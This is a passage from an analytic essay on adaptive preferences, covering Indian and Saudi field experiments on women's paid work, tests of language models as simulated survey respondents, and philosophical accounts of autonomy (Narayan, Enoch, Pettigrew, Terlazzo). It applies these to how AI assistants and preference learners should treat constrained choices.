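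The usual repair is to count options by the preferences a person could reasonably have, including ones he doesn't hold. Costella objects that there is no agreement on which preferences are reasonable, and that deriving them from a person's deeper values takes knowledge that even he may lack. She uses his actual preferences but changes which options count as essential. An option that is not his favourite still counts if he can compare it with his favourite, is not indifferent between them, and does not find it worse in every respect he cares about. Turning down such an option lets him express what he values. Bob now prefers farming overall, but medicine still appeals to him in some respects, so it counts. A therefore scores 2 and B scores 1, whether or not his preferences have adapted.

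The devout woman who would gain 2 from a job and lose 5 by going against her conscience shows why this is useful. She would refuse the job, but she sees something in its favour, so being able to refuse it gives her more freedom. A system can support giving her the option without claiming that she secretly wants to work. It also only has to ask her whether the job has any attraction, which is easier for her to answer.

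The method is only a partial alternative because it ranks sets of options and doesn't determine which option to recommend. The rule counts each essential option equally, so a minor choice of workplace weighs as much as the chance to work at all. Costella also acknowledges a limit she calls higher-order adaptation, in which a society shapes the concerns a person uses to judge her options. Her example is a woman in a conservative society who finds a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every respect. The rule gives no weight to adding the miniskirt, though having that option might make her freer.

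### Putting the question to her

For most near cases, the obvious way to learn what people would choose with more options is to ask them, but a hypothetical question can easily measure something else. Baber discusses surveys that asked whether a husband is justified in beating his wife in various situations, such as when she goes out without his permission. In Rwanda, 96% of women said it could be justified. Baber suspects many women were reporting what the local code allows, because someone who has never come across another code has little reason to separate what is permitted from what is right.

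She supports this with figures showing how quickly the answers changed. Between 2003 and 2013, the share of women in Nigeria who accepted wife-beating fell from 44% to 21%, and over a similar period it fell from 39% to 10% in Benin. Education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting it. In many of the countries studied, women who worked for pay were at least as likely to accept it as women who did not. This fits Baber's view that the answers changed because women heard about other ways of life. But the women's values or options could also have changed, or the women could have learned which answer educated people expect.

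A question about counterfactual preferences should therefore leave the woman as little as possible to assume. "Do you think wives should work?" invites her to recite the rule. "If your husband's family promised to go on supporting you, and the clinic offered you three mornings a week, would you try it for six months?" specifies the option, the penalty and the length of time. A second version could add that other wives in the village had accepted similar jobs. If her answer changed, that would show that her neighbours' conduct mattered, and the system could record her answer with that condition.

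She may still be wrong about what she would do. She might not believe the promise, or she might find the work duller than she imagined. Her answer is better evidence of what she would try than of what she would want after years of doing it.

### Having a language model predict her answer

Asking everyone is slow, and an assistant often has to reply to someone whose circumstances it barely knows. Developers could have a language model estimate what that person would say. Researchers already use models in place of survey respondents and have checked the results against real people's answers.

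Models are much better at reproducing the average answer than the differences between people. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on four questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They divided respondents into more than 600 groups by characteristics such as country, sex, age and education. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the median score for matching each group's answers was about 0.83. They also measured whether the groups that differed most in the survey also differed most in the models' answers. The median for that was about 0.06, close to no relationship. Training models on aggregate answers from Mexican respondents helped them match the Mexican average slightly better, but not the differences among Mexicans.

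Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared models' predictions for individuals with those of simple statistical baselines. One was a table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, all four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. The models also exaggerated how much identity determines opinion. Americans' politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. The larger models stereotyped people at least as much as the smallest did.

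The errors are worse for some of the people who matter most here. *SocioBench* (2025) found that models correctly predicted individuals' answers to sociological surveys only 30–40% of the time, and generally did worse for African respondents than for those in Europe, North America and Oceania. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used data on 64,000 people in 64 countries and found that four models made less accurate predictions for countries less represented in the training data.

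Giving a model more detail about a person may not help much. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", models given extensive information about a particular individual. The twins were only slightly more accurate than models given demographic information alone, and their answers were closer to those models' answers than to the real people's. The twins also stayed too close to the underlying model's default answers.

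Newer models were available by the end of 2026 and may do better. But all these tests concern answers that people have already given. Nobody can check a prediction of what a woman would say with more options until she gets them, and the people whose words trained the model mostly wrote under the limits they had. A model that can't reproduce how groups differ now is a poor guide to how they would differ under other conditions.

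The two kinds of error could also lead to opposite predictions. If the model relies on the stereotype of a rural wife with little schooling, it may predict that she would stay at home whatever anyone offered her, but if it gives its default answer, it may predict that she would take the job, as the people who wrote most of its training text might. The model's explanation, however fluent, would not reveal which error it had made. Developers could test for these errors by having the model predict how women will respond to a new option before a trial provides it, and comparing the predictions with a simple baseline, as Chen and colleagues did for ordinary survey answers.

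### When the estimator answers for her

The approach becomes paternalistic when the estimator's preferences replace the woman's, which can happen unintentionally. For example, a developer who values careers adds a job to the list of options, and a model trained on writing by people with similar values predicts that the woman would take it. The assistant then treats working as what she really wants, though she has never said so.

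If a system wrongly predicts what a woman would choose with more options, her objections may not correct the mistake, because the system can attribute them to her limited options. The same problem arises when a modeller classes her convictions as pressure. Baber's definition allows a similar response, because someone who doubts a woman's stated preference can always say that she lacks some relevant fact. Baber calls it "patronizing and insulting" to tell poor women that their preferences are deformed. It is hardly better to tell a woman that her preferences are not deformed but that a model can identify them better than she can.

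The safest protection is for the assistant to make its estimate specific and show it to her. It could say, "Some women in your position would take a job if their families agreed to it. Would you?" If she says no, it should accept her answer about that option and stop looking for others that might produce a yes. A wrong estimate wastes a few seconds of her time if the assistant has only mentioned a nearby employer, but if it has already drafted her application and left out her reasons for staying at home, she has to argue with it about what she wants.

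## What happened when women's options were widened

In the near case above, a woman's wages go into her own bank account. Field and colleagues tested this change in northern Madhya Pradesh, India, where they had also surveyed people about gossip and disapproval. They recorded how much women worked and, three years later, what the women said about wives who work.

### Paying women their own wages

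India's rural employment programme entitles each rural household to up to 100 days of paid work a year, at the same wage for men and women. When the experiment began in 2013, the programme paid all of a household's wages into one bank account. That account nearly always belonged to the male head of the household, so a wife's wages usually went to her husband.

Field and colleagues identified 5,851 couples in 197 village clusters. In each couple, someone had worked for the programme and the wife had no bank account of her own. The researchers randomly assigned the clusters to five groups. They changed nothing in one group and helped women open accounts in the other four. One of those four got only accounts, and the other three also got training, direct deposit of the women's wages, or both, respectively. In the training, which lasted about two hours, a facilitator used picture cards to tell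 the story of a woman who starts using a bank account.

The main comparison is between women who got only an account and women who also got training and direct deposit. The untouched villages are harder to use as a comparison because a national campaign soon reached them too, and by 2017, 63% of the women there had accounts. The estimates count every woman who was eligible for the full package, but the researchers managed to set up direct deposit for only 56% of them, so the effect on women who received their own wages was probably larger.

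This narrow change gave the women the option to work and receive the wages themselves. They could already take the jobs, and nobody promised that their families would go on protecting them if they did.

### More work

After a year, 28% of the women with the full package had worked for pay in the previous month, compared with 20% of those with only an account. Field and colleagues also combined several measures of work into an index. The package raised women's work on this index by 0.16 standard deviations after one year, where a standard deviation measures how much women in the accounts-only group differed from one another. After three years, the effect was 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

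These averages combine different results for women who had worked for the programme before the experiment and women who never had. Field and colleagues call the second group "socially constrained", because these women worked less and their husbands expected more disapproval from neighbours.

| Effect of the full package, in standard deviations | Work after one year | Work after three years | Own views after three years |
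|---|---|---|---|
| Women who had never worked for the programme | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Women who had | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

All three effects in the first row are clearly different from zero. In the second row, only the first-year effect is. These figures were published in 2021, and the 2019 working paper gave slightly different ones for the constrained women, 0.21 for work after one year and 0.22 for their views. The researchers had not announced in advance that they would focus on the full package, but the constrained women's results hold up after a correction for the many comparisons the researchers could have made.

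Before the 2017 survey, the government had begun paying more women's wages into their own accounts, so many women in the comparison group gained the same option. The fading in the second row therefore does not show that women lost interest in working.

The evidence is stronger for private jobs than for the public programme. Official records show 28% more women working for the programme in the past year, but the women's own reports show no clear increase, and Field and colleagues suspect that local leaders record work nobody did. Women's self-reported earnings from private jobs rose by 24%.

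Private employers usually paid in cash, so direct deposit did not affect those wages. If the package had only made public work more rewarding, women should have moved out of private jobs and into public ones. In *For women workers in India, direct deposit is 'digital empowerment'* (2021), Pande adds that better access to her earnings should normally lead a woman to work less, since she can get the same money with less effort. Women worked more, which suggests to her that some had wanted jobs all along and that their husbands' fear of stigma had held them back.

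Other explanations fit the results less well. The package did not change market wages for women, and the first-year effect was about the same whether or not a household had a child under eight, so child care is an unlikely cause. It is harder to rule out that husbands had been taking their wives' earnings and then began taking less. But that would also have limited the women's choices, so under either explanation some of them had been staying at home for reasons other than a dislike of work.

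### Somewhat different views

Field and colleagues asked about gender norms only in the 2017 survey, so they could compare groups of women but not track how any one woman's views changed. They asked whether women should be able to work outside the home, and whether respondents wanted a working wife for their son or a husband for their daughter who would let her work. They also described two families from the respondent's own caste and village, identical except that one wife worked for pay, and asked which woman was the better wife, mother and caretaker.

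Across all the women, the 2019 paper put the shift towards accepting women's work at 0.11 standard deviations, and a 2020 revision put it at 0.10. The published figures for the two groups of women imply an average of about the same size. Individual questions give a better idea of what moved:

| Women's answers | Account only | Full package |
|---|---|---|
| Women can work outside the home | 78% | 82% |
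| Wants a daughter-in-law who works | 35% | 43% |
| A working woman is the better wife | 54% | 62% |
| A working woman is the better mother | 51% | 54% |

The second and third differences are larger than chance would easily produce, but the first and last are not. The experiment therefore provides the least information about the question closest to the rule against wives working. The true effect on that question could be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 8.

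The answers about daughters-in-law are particularly interesting because, in Kandiyoti's account, older women rely on the service of their sons' wives. The women in the study were about 40 on average. Some may have come to approve of working wives in general. Others, having seen that wages can reach a wife's own account, may have decided that a second earner would be useful to the household. They would then have changed their minds about what benefits their families, but possibly not about how women should live.

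### Why the views might have moved

When both work and stated views change, at least three explanations are possible. The first is that the women had been making a bargain. They supported the rule while a job brought them trouble and no money, and stopped supporting it once they could keep the wages.

The second explanation, which Field and colleagues prefer, is that working changed what the women valued. In their model, a woman who starts working may come to take pride in earning, or may adjust her values to fit her new life. They also suggest she may find that her children don't suffer, which would correct a belief rather than change a value. Answers to the question about mothers changed only slightly, which gives little support to that last possibility, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

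The third is that the women became more willing to speak. A wife with her own money has less to fear from disagreeing with her husband. The women may also have guessed what the interviewers hoped to hear, and Field and colleagues acknowledge that a government programme could carry some moral weight. But if women had only been trying to please, answers to the plainest question, whether women can work, should have changed at least as much as answers to the others. They changed less than answers to two of the other questions, although 78% of the women already agreed, which left less room for an increase.

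The difference between the two groups of women fits both explanations. The women who had never worked for the programme kept up their extra work and changed their views, while those who had worked for it did neither. The first explanation predicts this because, by 2017, many of the comparison women with programme experience were also receiving their own wages, so their options as well as their behaviour had become more like those of the women they were compared with. The gap between the effects on views, 0.19 and 0.06, could also be chance.

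Timing would help to separate these explanations, but a single survey after three years can't show when women's views changed. A woman who was bargaining should change her view once she trusts that the wages will reach her, even if she never takes a job. If work itself changes values, the shift should come later and only among women who work or who know women who do. Researchers could ask each woman for her views by anonymous ballot, to reduce the pressure to please, before she gets the account, a few weeks afterwards and again after some years.

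### Husbands and the neighbours' opinion

Field and colleagues distinguish people's own beliefs about what women should do (actual norms) from their beliefs about what others think (perceived norms). Survey answers about gossip and disapproval, collected in 2017 in the villages that received no intervention, suggested that the two can differ.

How badly men misjudged their neighbours depends on which question is used to measure the neighbours' actual views. In the accounts-only villages, men expected 57% of the community to disapprove of a working woman's husband. When asked directly, 33% of men said that women cannot work, which makes the estimate 24 points too high. But when the men compared the two imaginary families, 48% said that the man whose wife stayed at home was the better husband, which makes it only 9 points too high.

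The husbands' views did not become more accepting, although their wives were working more. This is the experiment's clearest case of behaviour changing without a change in endorsement, but the behaviour was the wives' and the endorsement was their husbands'. It suggests that the husbands' opposition had limited their wives, and that a wife could overcome it without changing her husband's mind. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the study, *Strengthening Women's Financial Control Through Personal Bank Accounts*, husbands also did more public work, perhaps to replace income that their wives now controlled. They may therefore have had their own reasons to keep supporting the rule.

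Field and colleagues conclude that husbands came to expect less disapproval from others, but this finding is weaker than the one about women's own views. With the full package, men thought that 47% of the community would not look down on a working woman's husband, compared with 43% in the accounts-only villages. The figure was 46% in the untouched villages, so the package may have done little. Women's own views were more accepting with the full package than in either of the other groups.

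A Saudi experiment tested the effect of perceived norms directly. By custom, a Saudi husband usually makes the final decision about whether his wife works. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home but greatly underestimated how many similar men, even their own neighbours, agreed with them. *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021), a paper about Qatar, reports that 87% of the men in the Saudi study were supporters.

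Bursztyn and colleagues then told some of the men, chosen at random, the true level of support. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, even though they had to give something up to do so. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. In a separate experiment with a local company, telling women the true level of support led some to switch to a job outside the home.

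No law, wage or bank account had changed. The men had been responding to disapproval that was mostly imaginary, and accurate information was enough to change their decisions because they already favoured women working. Their wives had still faced a real limit, because a husband's refusal constrained them even when it came from a mistaken fear. A preference learner that watched these families before the experiment would have inferred that the men opposed women's work and that their wives preferred to stay at home. It would probably have been wrong about most of the men and at least some of the women.

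People can also privately support women working and still have reservations about it. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for working women, but it found markedly different patterns when the questions concerned how a woman's job affects her family. An assistant that told a user "most men here support women working" would be reporting the answer to one question when the user might be worried about another.

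### Changing views without changing options

The experiments described so far changed what women could do, or what people believed would happen if they did it. *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran, 2022) tested whether discussion alone can change views. Indian adolescents took part in classroom discussions about gender equality for two and a half years. The programme made their attitudes 0.18 standard deviations more supportive of equality, which Dhar and colleagues equate to converting 16% of regressive attitudes. The effect was still there two years after the classes ended.

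The students may have learned only which answers their teachers liked. To check this, Dhar and colleagues calculated a social desirability score for each student, which measures how strongly a person tends to give answers that look good. If the classes had taught students only what to say, the apparent change should be concentrated among those with high scores. The check is sensible, but the score measures a general habit, so a student who rarely tries to impress anyone could still have learned, over two and a half years, which answers this programme's teachers wanted.

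Behaviour is a better check. The students, especially the boys, said they behaved more equally, but this was again self-reported. Dhar and colleagues found only weak evidence of an effect on two measures based on what students chose to do. The classes clearly changed what students said, and the persistence of the answers suggests that they changed some students' views too. It is less certain how far they changed what students do.

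The 0.18 is close to the 0.19 for constrained women in Madhya Pradesh, although the two studies used different scales and can't be compared exactly. A shift of this size can evidently happen without any new option, so the change in the Madhya Pradesh women's answers doesn't by itself show that they had been bargaining. The case for a bargain also depends on their extra work and on the absence of lessons about gender from the package.

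### When the new option did not reach the rule

Some programmes have widened women's options and left the restrictive norm in place. In the Indian state of Bihar, the government gave schoolgirls cash to buy bicycles. The International Growth Centre brief *Making the Workplace Work for Women* (2019) summarises research by Mitra and Moene on the girls' later lives. They were more likely to finish their education and to look for better work outside farming, and they married and had children later. Yet many said that their families did not permit them to work.

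The girls had raised their ambitions, but their families still upheld the rule. This does not show that the rule expressed a fixed value, because the bicycle grant helped girls get to school without addressing what their parents feared would happen if they took jobs.

Loans to women have often had even less effect. *Effects of Interventions to Improve Access to Financial Services*, a survey of the evidence from poorer countries, cites a review of 25 studies that found microcredit had, at best, small and statistically insignificant effects on women's control over household resources. Finance for women's businesses often fails to raise their profits, and one suggested reason is that the money ends up in men's businesses. If a husband takes the loan, his wife has gained a debt and no new option, so her continued support for the household's rules is no evidence of what she would do with money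 of her own. The same survey suggests that paying women directly, as in Madhya Pradesh, may give them more control.

Researchers need to check that a woman could use the new option before they count her unchanged endorsement as evidence of a value. Field and colleagues checked bank records and asked whether women visited the bank and felt able to use it alone. A woman's endorsement is much better evidence if it persists after she has used the option than if the option was only formally available to her.

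A woman's continued support for a rule after her options widen still isn't conclusive evidence that she believes in it. Suppose a woman takes a job once she can keep her own wages, but goes on saying that wives should stay at home. A limit had clearly been keeping her from work. But she may still support the rule because she believes in it, because she thinks her own case is an exception, or because praising it helps keep her neighbours friendly now that she has broken it.

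### What an average cannot tell about one woman

None of these experiments identifies which individuals were bargaining. Each woman in Madhya Pradesh either got the full package or did not, so nobody can observe what she would have said in the other group.

Out of 100 women, 35 want a daughter-in-law who works if they have only an account, and 43 do if they have the full package. These totals don't show how many women changed their minds because of the package. The simplest explanation is that 8 came to want a daughter-in-law who works and the other 92 kept their views, but the totals would be the same if 20 came to want one and 12 others stopped wanting one. The number who came to want one could be anywhere from 8 to 43.

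If the package put nobody off, the number is 8. That assumption may be roughly true here, but women's resistance to China's Marriage Law of 1950 suggests that it is not safe in general. Some women may respond to their neighbours' new freedom by defending the old rule more firmly, because they have more to lose from its decline. The 8 may not all be former bargainers, since some could have acquired a new value at work or become more willing to say what they had always thought. The 57 who still did not want a working daughter-in-law may not all hold that view as a value either. The package dealt with wages, and some of these women may have been responding to a penalty that it did not affect.

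Knowing more about a woman helps only slightly in telling whether her preferences reflect her values or her limited options. The package had a more lasting effect on women who had never worked for the programme, so a system could reasonably expect control of wages to affect a new user like them more. But that effect is an average over a group, and some of those women surely wanted to stay at home.

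For AI developers, the experiments are most useful as the second environment that a learner needs to separate limits from values. If a model trained on data from the accounts-only villages predicts that women with the full package will work no more than the others, it has probably treated a limit as a dislike of work.

An assistant can tell an individual woman that in villages like hers, more women took paid work when the wages went into their own accounts, but it cannot infer from the experiment that she would do the same.

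## Deferring to the choice people make now

Suppose a clinic offers the woman three mornings of work a week. She knows that her family would stop protecting her if she accepted, so she asks an AI assistant to help her write a polite refusal. An assistant that defers to her present choice writes the letter.

Deferring requires much less information than the other two approaches, because the system needs only her request. It would have to know her limits to model them, and it would have to predict what she would choose with more options to act on that choice. It may be impossible to check that prediction. But she made her request under the threat of a penalty, and philosophers disagree about how much authority such a choice has.

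### A thin test of autonomy

Narayan, who described women's compliance as a choice between bundles, thinks a constrained choice usually has enough authority to protect it from the state. Liberal feminists, she observes, often say that a woman's choice deserves respect because she made it autonomously. Some then define autonomy so demandingly that many women in other cultures fail to qualify, and since they offer no other ground for respect, those women's choices lose all protection. Narayan's own argument has four premises and a conclusion:

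1. An adult chooses autonomously if she has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerces her.
2. She still chooses autonomously under heavy social pressure, even if it leaves her only one option that she finds morally acceptable.
3. Outsiders can't reliably apply a more demanding standard, because autonomy is hard to gauge in one person and varies widely among women who follow the same practice.
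4. When a state forces women to give up a practice, it often takes away liberty they have for the sake of autonomy they might gain.
5. A state should therefore not ban a practice on the ground that the women who follow it aren't really choosing.

Narayan calls the notion of autonomy in the first two premises "thin". To support the fourth, she points to policies that forced women to stop veiling and so exposed them to surveillance and terror. She asks readers to imagine police who chase women for wearing make-up and manhandle them while scrubbing their faces.

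Her remarks on arranged marriage bear on the third premise. Many women she knew in India were strongly pressured to accept such marriages, and she judged that some who gave in had a realistic sense of what they were agreeing to, and why. She adds that people may see their situation more clearly when oppression is blatant than when it is subtle. The woman with the job offer can say exactly what she would have to give up to accept it. Someone whose colleagues merely raise their eyebrows at working mothers might find it much harder to say what influenced her. A system that discounted choices in proportion to the visible pressure on them would therefore discount some of the best-informed ones.

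Under the thin test, someone can respect the woman's refusal and still try to get her a better offer. Narayan supports policies that protect women from coercion, safeguard their rights and give them access to education and jobs, because these increase both liberty and autonomy.

But Narayan's argument is about what a state may force people to do. An assistant that privately concludes that the woman would rather work hasn't forced her to do anything, so the fourth premise doesn't cover it. Anyone who extends Narayan's conclusion to AI systems needs other reasons.

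There are good reasons for an assistant to defer to the woman's present choice. The third premise applies more strongly to an assistant than to most outsiders, because it may have only a few lines of text to go on. She would also suffer the consequences of any mistake. If the assistant wrote such a hesitant refusal that the clinic called her home to ask again, she could lose her family's protection over a job she had tried to turn down. And a ban is public, whereas she might never learn that software had reinterpreted her request.

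These are reasons for the assistant to do what she asks, but not to keep quiet about a job she could do at home, because she would still make the decision herself after hearing about it.

### When injustice shapes what someone wants

A test this thin also protects choices that people make because oppression has changed what they want. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that those choices have less authority. He distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and non-alienation if her own deep commitments determine what happens. His argument is about non-alienation.

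Enoch's central example is a young woman in a conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Suppose she identifies with this choice completely. Theories that equate autonomy with inner harmony would count her as fully autonomous, which implies that the more thoroughly oppression worked, the more autonomous it would leave people. Enoch finds that unacceptable. He also doesn't think the problem is simply that she prefers something bad for her, because another woman might give up food out of love in a place where nobody expected it, and her choice could be entirely her own.

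He concludes that the difference lies in how the preference arose. A preference is not autonomous if unjust conditions, which violated that person's own rights, shaped it in the appropriate way. He tries the criterion on several cases:

- A teenager wants above all to compose great music, learns that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy even to a great career in music. Nobody wronged her, so the criterion finds no fault with her preference. If somebody had lied to her about her talent, it would.
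- The fox who decides that the grapes are sour has not suffered an injustice either. But if he had a right to the grapes and Aesop took them away to get a story out of it, his new preference would not be autonomous.
- A kidnapper locks someone in a room with a piano for years, and the victim comes to love playing. Injustice is part of the history of this preference, but not in the appropriate way, so the love of music is still the victim's own.

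Enoch admits that he can't fully explain what "the appropriate way" means. He treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played in shaping the preference. A person can make such a preference her own by endorsing it later, perhaps with a clear understanding of where it came from.

Enoch argues that if a preference fails the test, the usual autonomy-based reason not to interfere with choices based on it weakens and may disappear. He calls this conclusion dangerous. He cautions that failing the test is never in itself a reason to interfere, that interference often works badly, and that refusing to take a woman's decision seriously still seems to violate her sovereignty.

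On Enoch's account, the criterion does not count against the woman's letter, even though an unjust penalty caused her to write it. In his sense, a preference is adaptive only if a person's ranking of the same options has changed because one of them is out of reach. A teenager who still ranks music first, but picks philosophy over law because music is impossible, has not adapted. The woman has not adapted either, because she still ranks a job with protection above everything else, even though the injustice took that option away.

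Enoch explicitly treats bargains with patriarchy in this way. He holds that a bad set of options does not weaken the reasons against interfering with the choice a person makes from it. He even sees some value in choosing the least bad option instead of just ending up with it. He and Narayan therefore agree about the letter.

They would disagree about a woman who no longer wants the job. Suppose years of living with the penalty have convinced her that a job would be worthless to her even if her family went on protecting her. Her refusal passes the thin test as easily as the first woman's, but on Enoch's view the autonomy-based reason to respect it is much weaker. Both women send the assistant the same request. Enoch concedes that it may be almost impossible to tell which description fits a real case, and that the inquiry itself may be morally unacceptable. The assistant would have to question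 a woman about the origins of her beliefs before writing three sentences to a clinic.

Enoch's article also raises a difficulty for Narayan's first premise. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick, he doubts that anyone can define coercion without moral terms. If the woman's family owes her protection, their threat to withdraw it looks like coercion, and she might fail even the thin test, but if protection is a favour, they are only declining to continue it. Narayan presumably means such women to pass, since she allows for choices with a single acceptable option, but her test isn't as neutral as it appears.

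### Good preferences with unjust causes

In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) accepts that the content of a preference can't settle whether it is autonomous. He doubts that a history of injustice settles it either, and gives two counterexamples.

In the first, a gay man in a severely homophobic society values solving his problems alone. He can't stop street attacks or police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them, and would choose to do so even if he could defeat the homophobia on his own. Oppression changed his preferences, yet Pettigrew hesitates to say that his choices are not autonomous.

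The second is a society that believes men are innately wise and so never criticises or restrains boys. It gives girls plenty of freedom but criticises them when they are selfish or cruel, which is how many people today think all children should be raised. The men end up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. The society treats women unjustly by regarding them as less capable of running their own lives, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women's values are any less their own.

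Enoch has a reply to each. The activist may have made his preference his own by reflecting on it. Enoch already holds that a preference someone instils by unjust means can lack autonomy even if it is a good one, so he could accept that the women's preferences lack it. The second reply will persuade only people who share his intuition. The first is more convincing, but if reflection can restore a preference's authority, then a devout woman who has thought hard about her upbringing and still wants to stay at home has as good a claim as the activist. An observer using Enoch's criterion could then conclude little about her until someone had found out how she had reflected.

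Pettigrew also worries that Enoch's account may be circular. He imagines a society that offers women roles in which they care for others and men roles that reward self-interest. Women grow up moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred, and everyone gets what they want. Whether this society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether people's preferences are suspect. But on Enoch's account, whether their preferences are suspect depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew's point is that these questions may have no answer, not merely that an observer would find the answer hard to discover.

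The circle matters less where an injustice is obvious without asking what anyone prefers, as when a husband beats his wife for taking a job. The case of the family that withdraws its support is less clear, and that of the society with contented carers is less clear still. Enoch acknowledges that people disagree deeply about which ways of raising girls are unjust, and he is willing to take sides. If an AI developer with users in many countries used his criterion to decide whose preferences count, it would have to take the same sides on their behalf, usually without telling them.

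Pettigrew agrees with Enoch about bargains. His example is a gay man who would rather have a relationship with a woman and remain in his religious community than have one with a man and be thrown out. The man has weighed each relationship together with its consequences, so his preference isn't adaptive.

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that the fact that a preference is adaptive doesn't explain why anyone should discount it, and that any real fault must lie elsewhere. Harmless cases support him. For example, Nussbaum describes a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird, and nobody thinks the child's new contentment is suspect.

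Enoch does find a flaw in adaptation itself. Someone who stops wanting a thing because it hurts to want it resembles someone who believes that the number of stars is even because he was offered money to believe it. Both have reasons that concern the benefits of the attitude and have no bearing on whether the thing is desirable or the belief is true. But Enoch thinks this flaw doesn't undermine a person's autonomy, and that adapting can still be sensible. So even on his view, adaptation explains little about when to defer.

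If Dorsey is right, a developer who tags feedback as "adaptive" still does not know what to do with it. The woman's support for the rule may not hold elsewhere because it depends on her lacking a particular option. This explanation is complete, shows the developer which new circumstances to worry about, and implies no defect in her or her preferences.

### What respect requires

An assistant could write the woman's letter and still treat her opinions as if they didn't count. Terlazzo (2014) draws this distinction for states in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*. A state shows people primary recognition respect when it lets them live by their own convictions, and secondary recognition respect when it also treats them as authorities on their own good.

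Terlazzo uses this distinction to criticize Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. Nussbaum wants governments to provide these opportunities without forcing anyone to use them, which satisfies the first kind of respect. But Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account denies the second kind to people who see no value in an item on the list, because it implies that they are mistaken about what makes a life fully human.

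She also finds it unfair to people who have already suffered. Two women might both conclude, after long reflection, that it is wrong for women to go to school, though only the first had the chance of an education. If an adaptive preference is one that conflicts with the list and began in deprivation, the first woman remains an authority on her own good, but the second can regain that standing only by changing her mind.

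Terlazzo suggests a different test: whether people would be very unlikely to want a preference if they reflected on it in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's could still help identify what may be getting in the way of people's reflection, but it would not be used to judge their conclusions. This test brings respect for present choices closer to the second approach, because it relies on what people would think under other conditions. Somebody still has to estimate what they would think, and that estimate can go wrong in the same ways as other predictions of counterfactual preferences.

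Both kinds of respect are easy to show to the woman with the job offer. Terlazzo notes that the hardest cases are those in which a person denies that something is good at all, rather than those that involve trade-offs between goods. This woman says that the job is worth having and that she can't afford to take it. An assistant that believes her on both points treats her as an authority on them. If it stored the conclusion "prefers not to work", it would misrepresent her view of her own good, even if it had written the letter she wanted.

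A devout woman who sees no value in work outside the home is a harder case. If the assistant carries out her request but marks her conviction to be discounted in training because it treats the conviction as a product of pressure, it shows her primary respect and withholds secondary respect.

Terlazzo's argument is about states, and she allows individuals to think one another mistaken about how to live. A company's assistant is between the two. Users can leave it more easily than they can leave a country, but one model applies the same judgment to all of them, without a friend's knowledge of each. That is a reason to hold it closer to the state's standard in judgments about what is good for its users.

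### Three things an AI system can do with her choice

"Deference" can refer to at least three acts, which rest on different assumptions. The table compares two women, the one who made a bargain and a devout one who would stay at home whatever her options were.

| What the system does | What it assumes | The bargain | The conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the refusal she asks for | The decision is hers | Right | Right |
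| Records that she values staying at home | She would hold this view with other options | Wrong | Right |
| Cites her support as a reason to keep the rule | Her support justifies limits on her and on others | Wrong | Wrong, because the rule also binds women who disagree |

The case for writing the letter is strong because it holds whichever woman is asking. Narayan's thin test covers both. Enoch adds that if the refusal is a bargain, the woman is entitled at least to keep the best option society has left her. The same reasoning would support helping her accept the job if she decided to risk the penalty, but not helping her bully a daughter-in-law into giving up work, because that decision belongs to the daughter-in-law.

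By contrast, whether she values staying at home is a question of fact that her right to decide doesn't answer. Begon describes a parallel case in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*. Someone with a mobility impairment can afford to adapt their home or to pursue leisure activities, but not both, and they adapt the home. The choice is rational and a good guide to what they need now, but it isn't evidence that they think leisure is unimportant or that they gave it up voluntarily.

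Begon calls these "justice adaptive choices", meaning choices that are a poor guide to what a person is owed. She considers them non-autonomous because circumstances prevent the person from pursuing what they value. Enoch thinks a choice among bad options can still have some of the value of autonomy. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because Begon also says the state should leave the choice alone. She wants the state to ask the people affected what alternatives are missing, and then supply them.

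An AI system can slip from the first act to the second without anyone deciding it should. Suppose a thousand wives ask for help refusing jobs, and each rates the resulting letter highly. A reward model could learn from this that a good assistant carries out the user's decision clearly and politely, or that wives should refuse jobs. Both lessons fit the ratings equally well if nobody in the data accepted a job.

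Developers can make the second lesson less likely by including letters of acceptance that users rated just as highly, and by keeping the request together with its reason, such as the loss of protection.

Anyone who cites her support as a reason to keep the rule also claims that her choice from a set of options justifies the set. Enoch traces this mistake to John Stuart Mill, who condemned Mormon polygamy but opposed using state force against it because the women took part voluntarily. Enoch objects that Mill treated the women's consent as settling the question, though he doesn't say that the state should have intervened.

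He points out that consent is usually consent to one thing rather than another. A woman may agree to become a man's third wife because her community offers her no monogamous marriage and would stigmatise her if she stayed single. She has consented to this marriage rather than to none, but "not to that set of options". Similarly, someone who hands her wallet to a robber has chosen sensibly. A bystander who cared about her would not endanger her by snatching it back, but nobody would cite her choice in defence of robbery.

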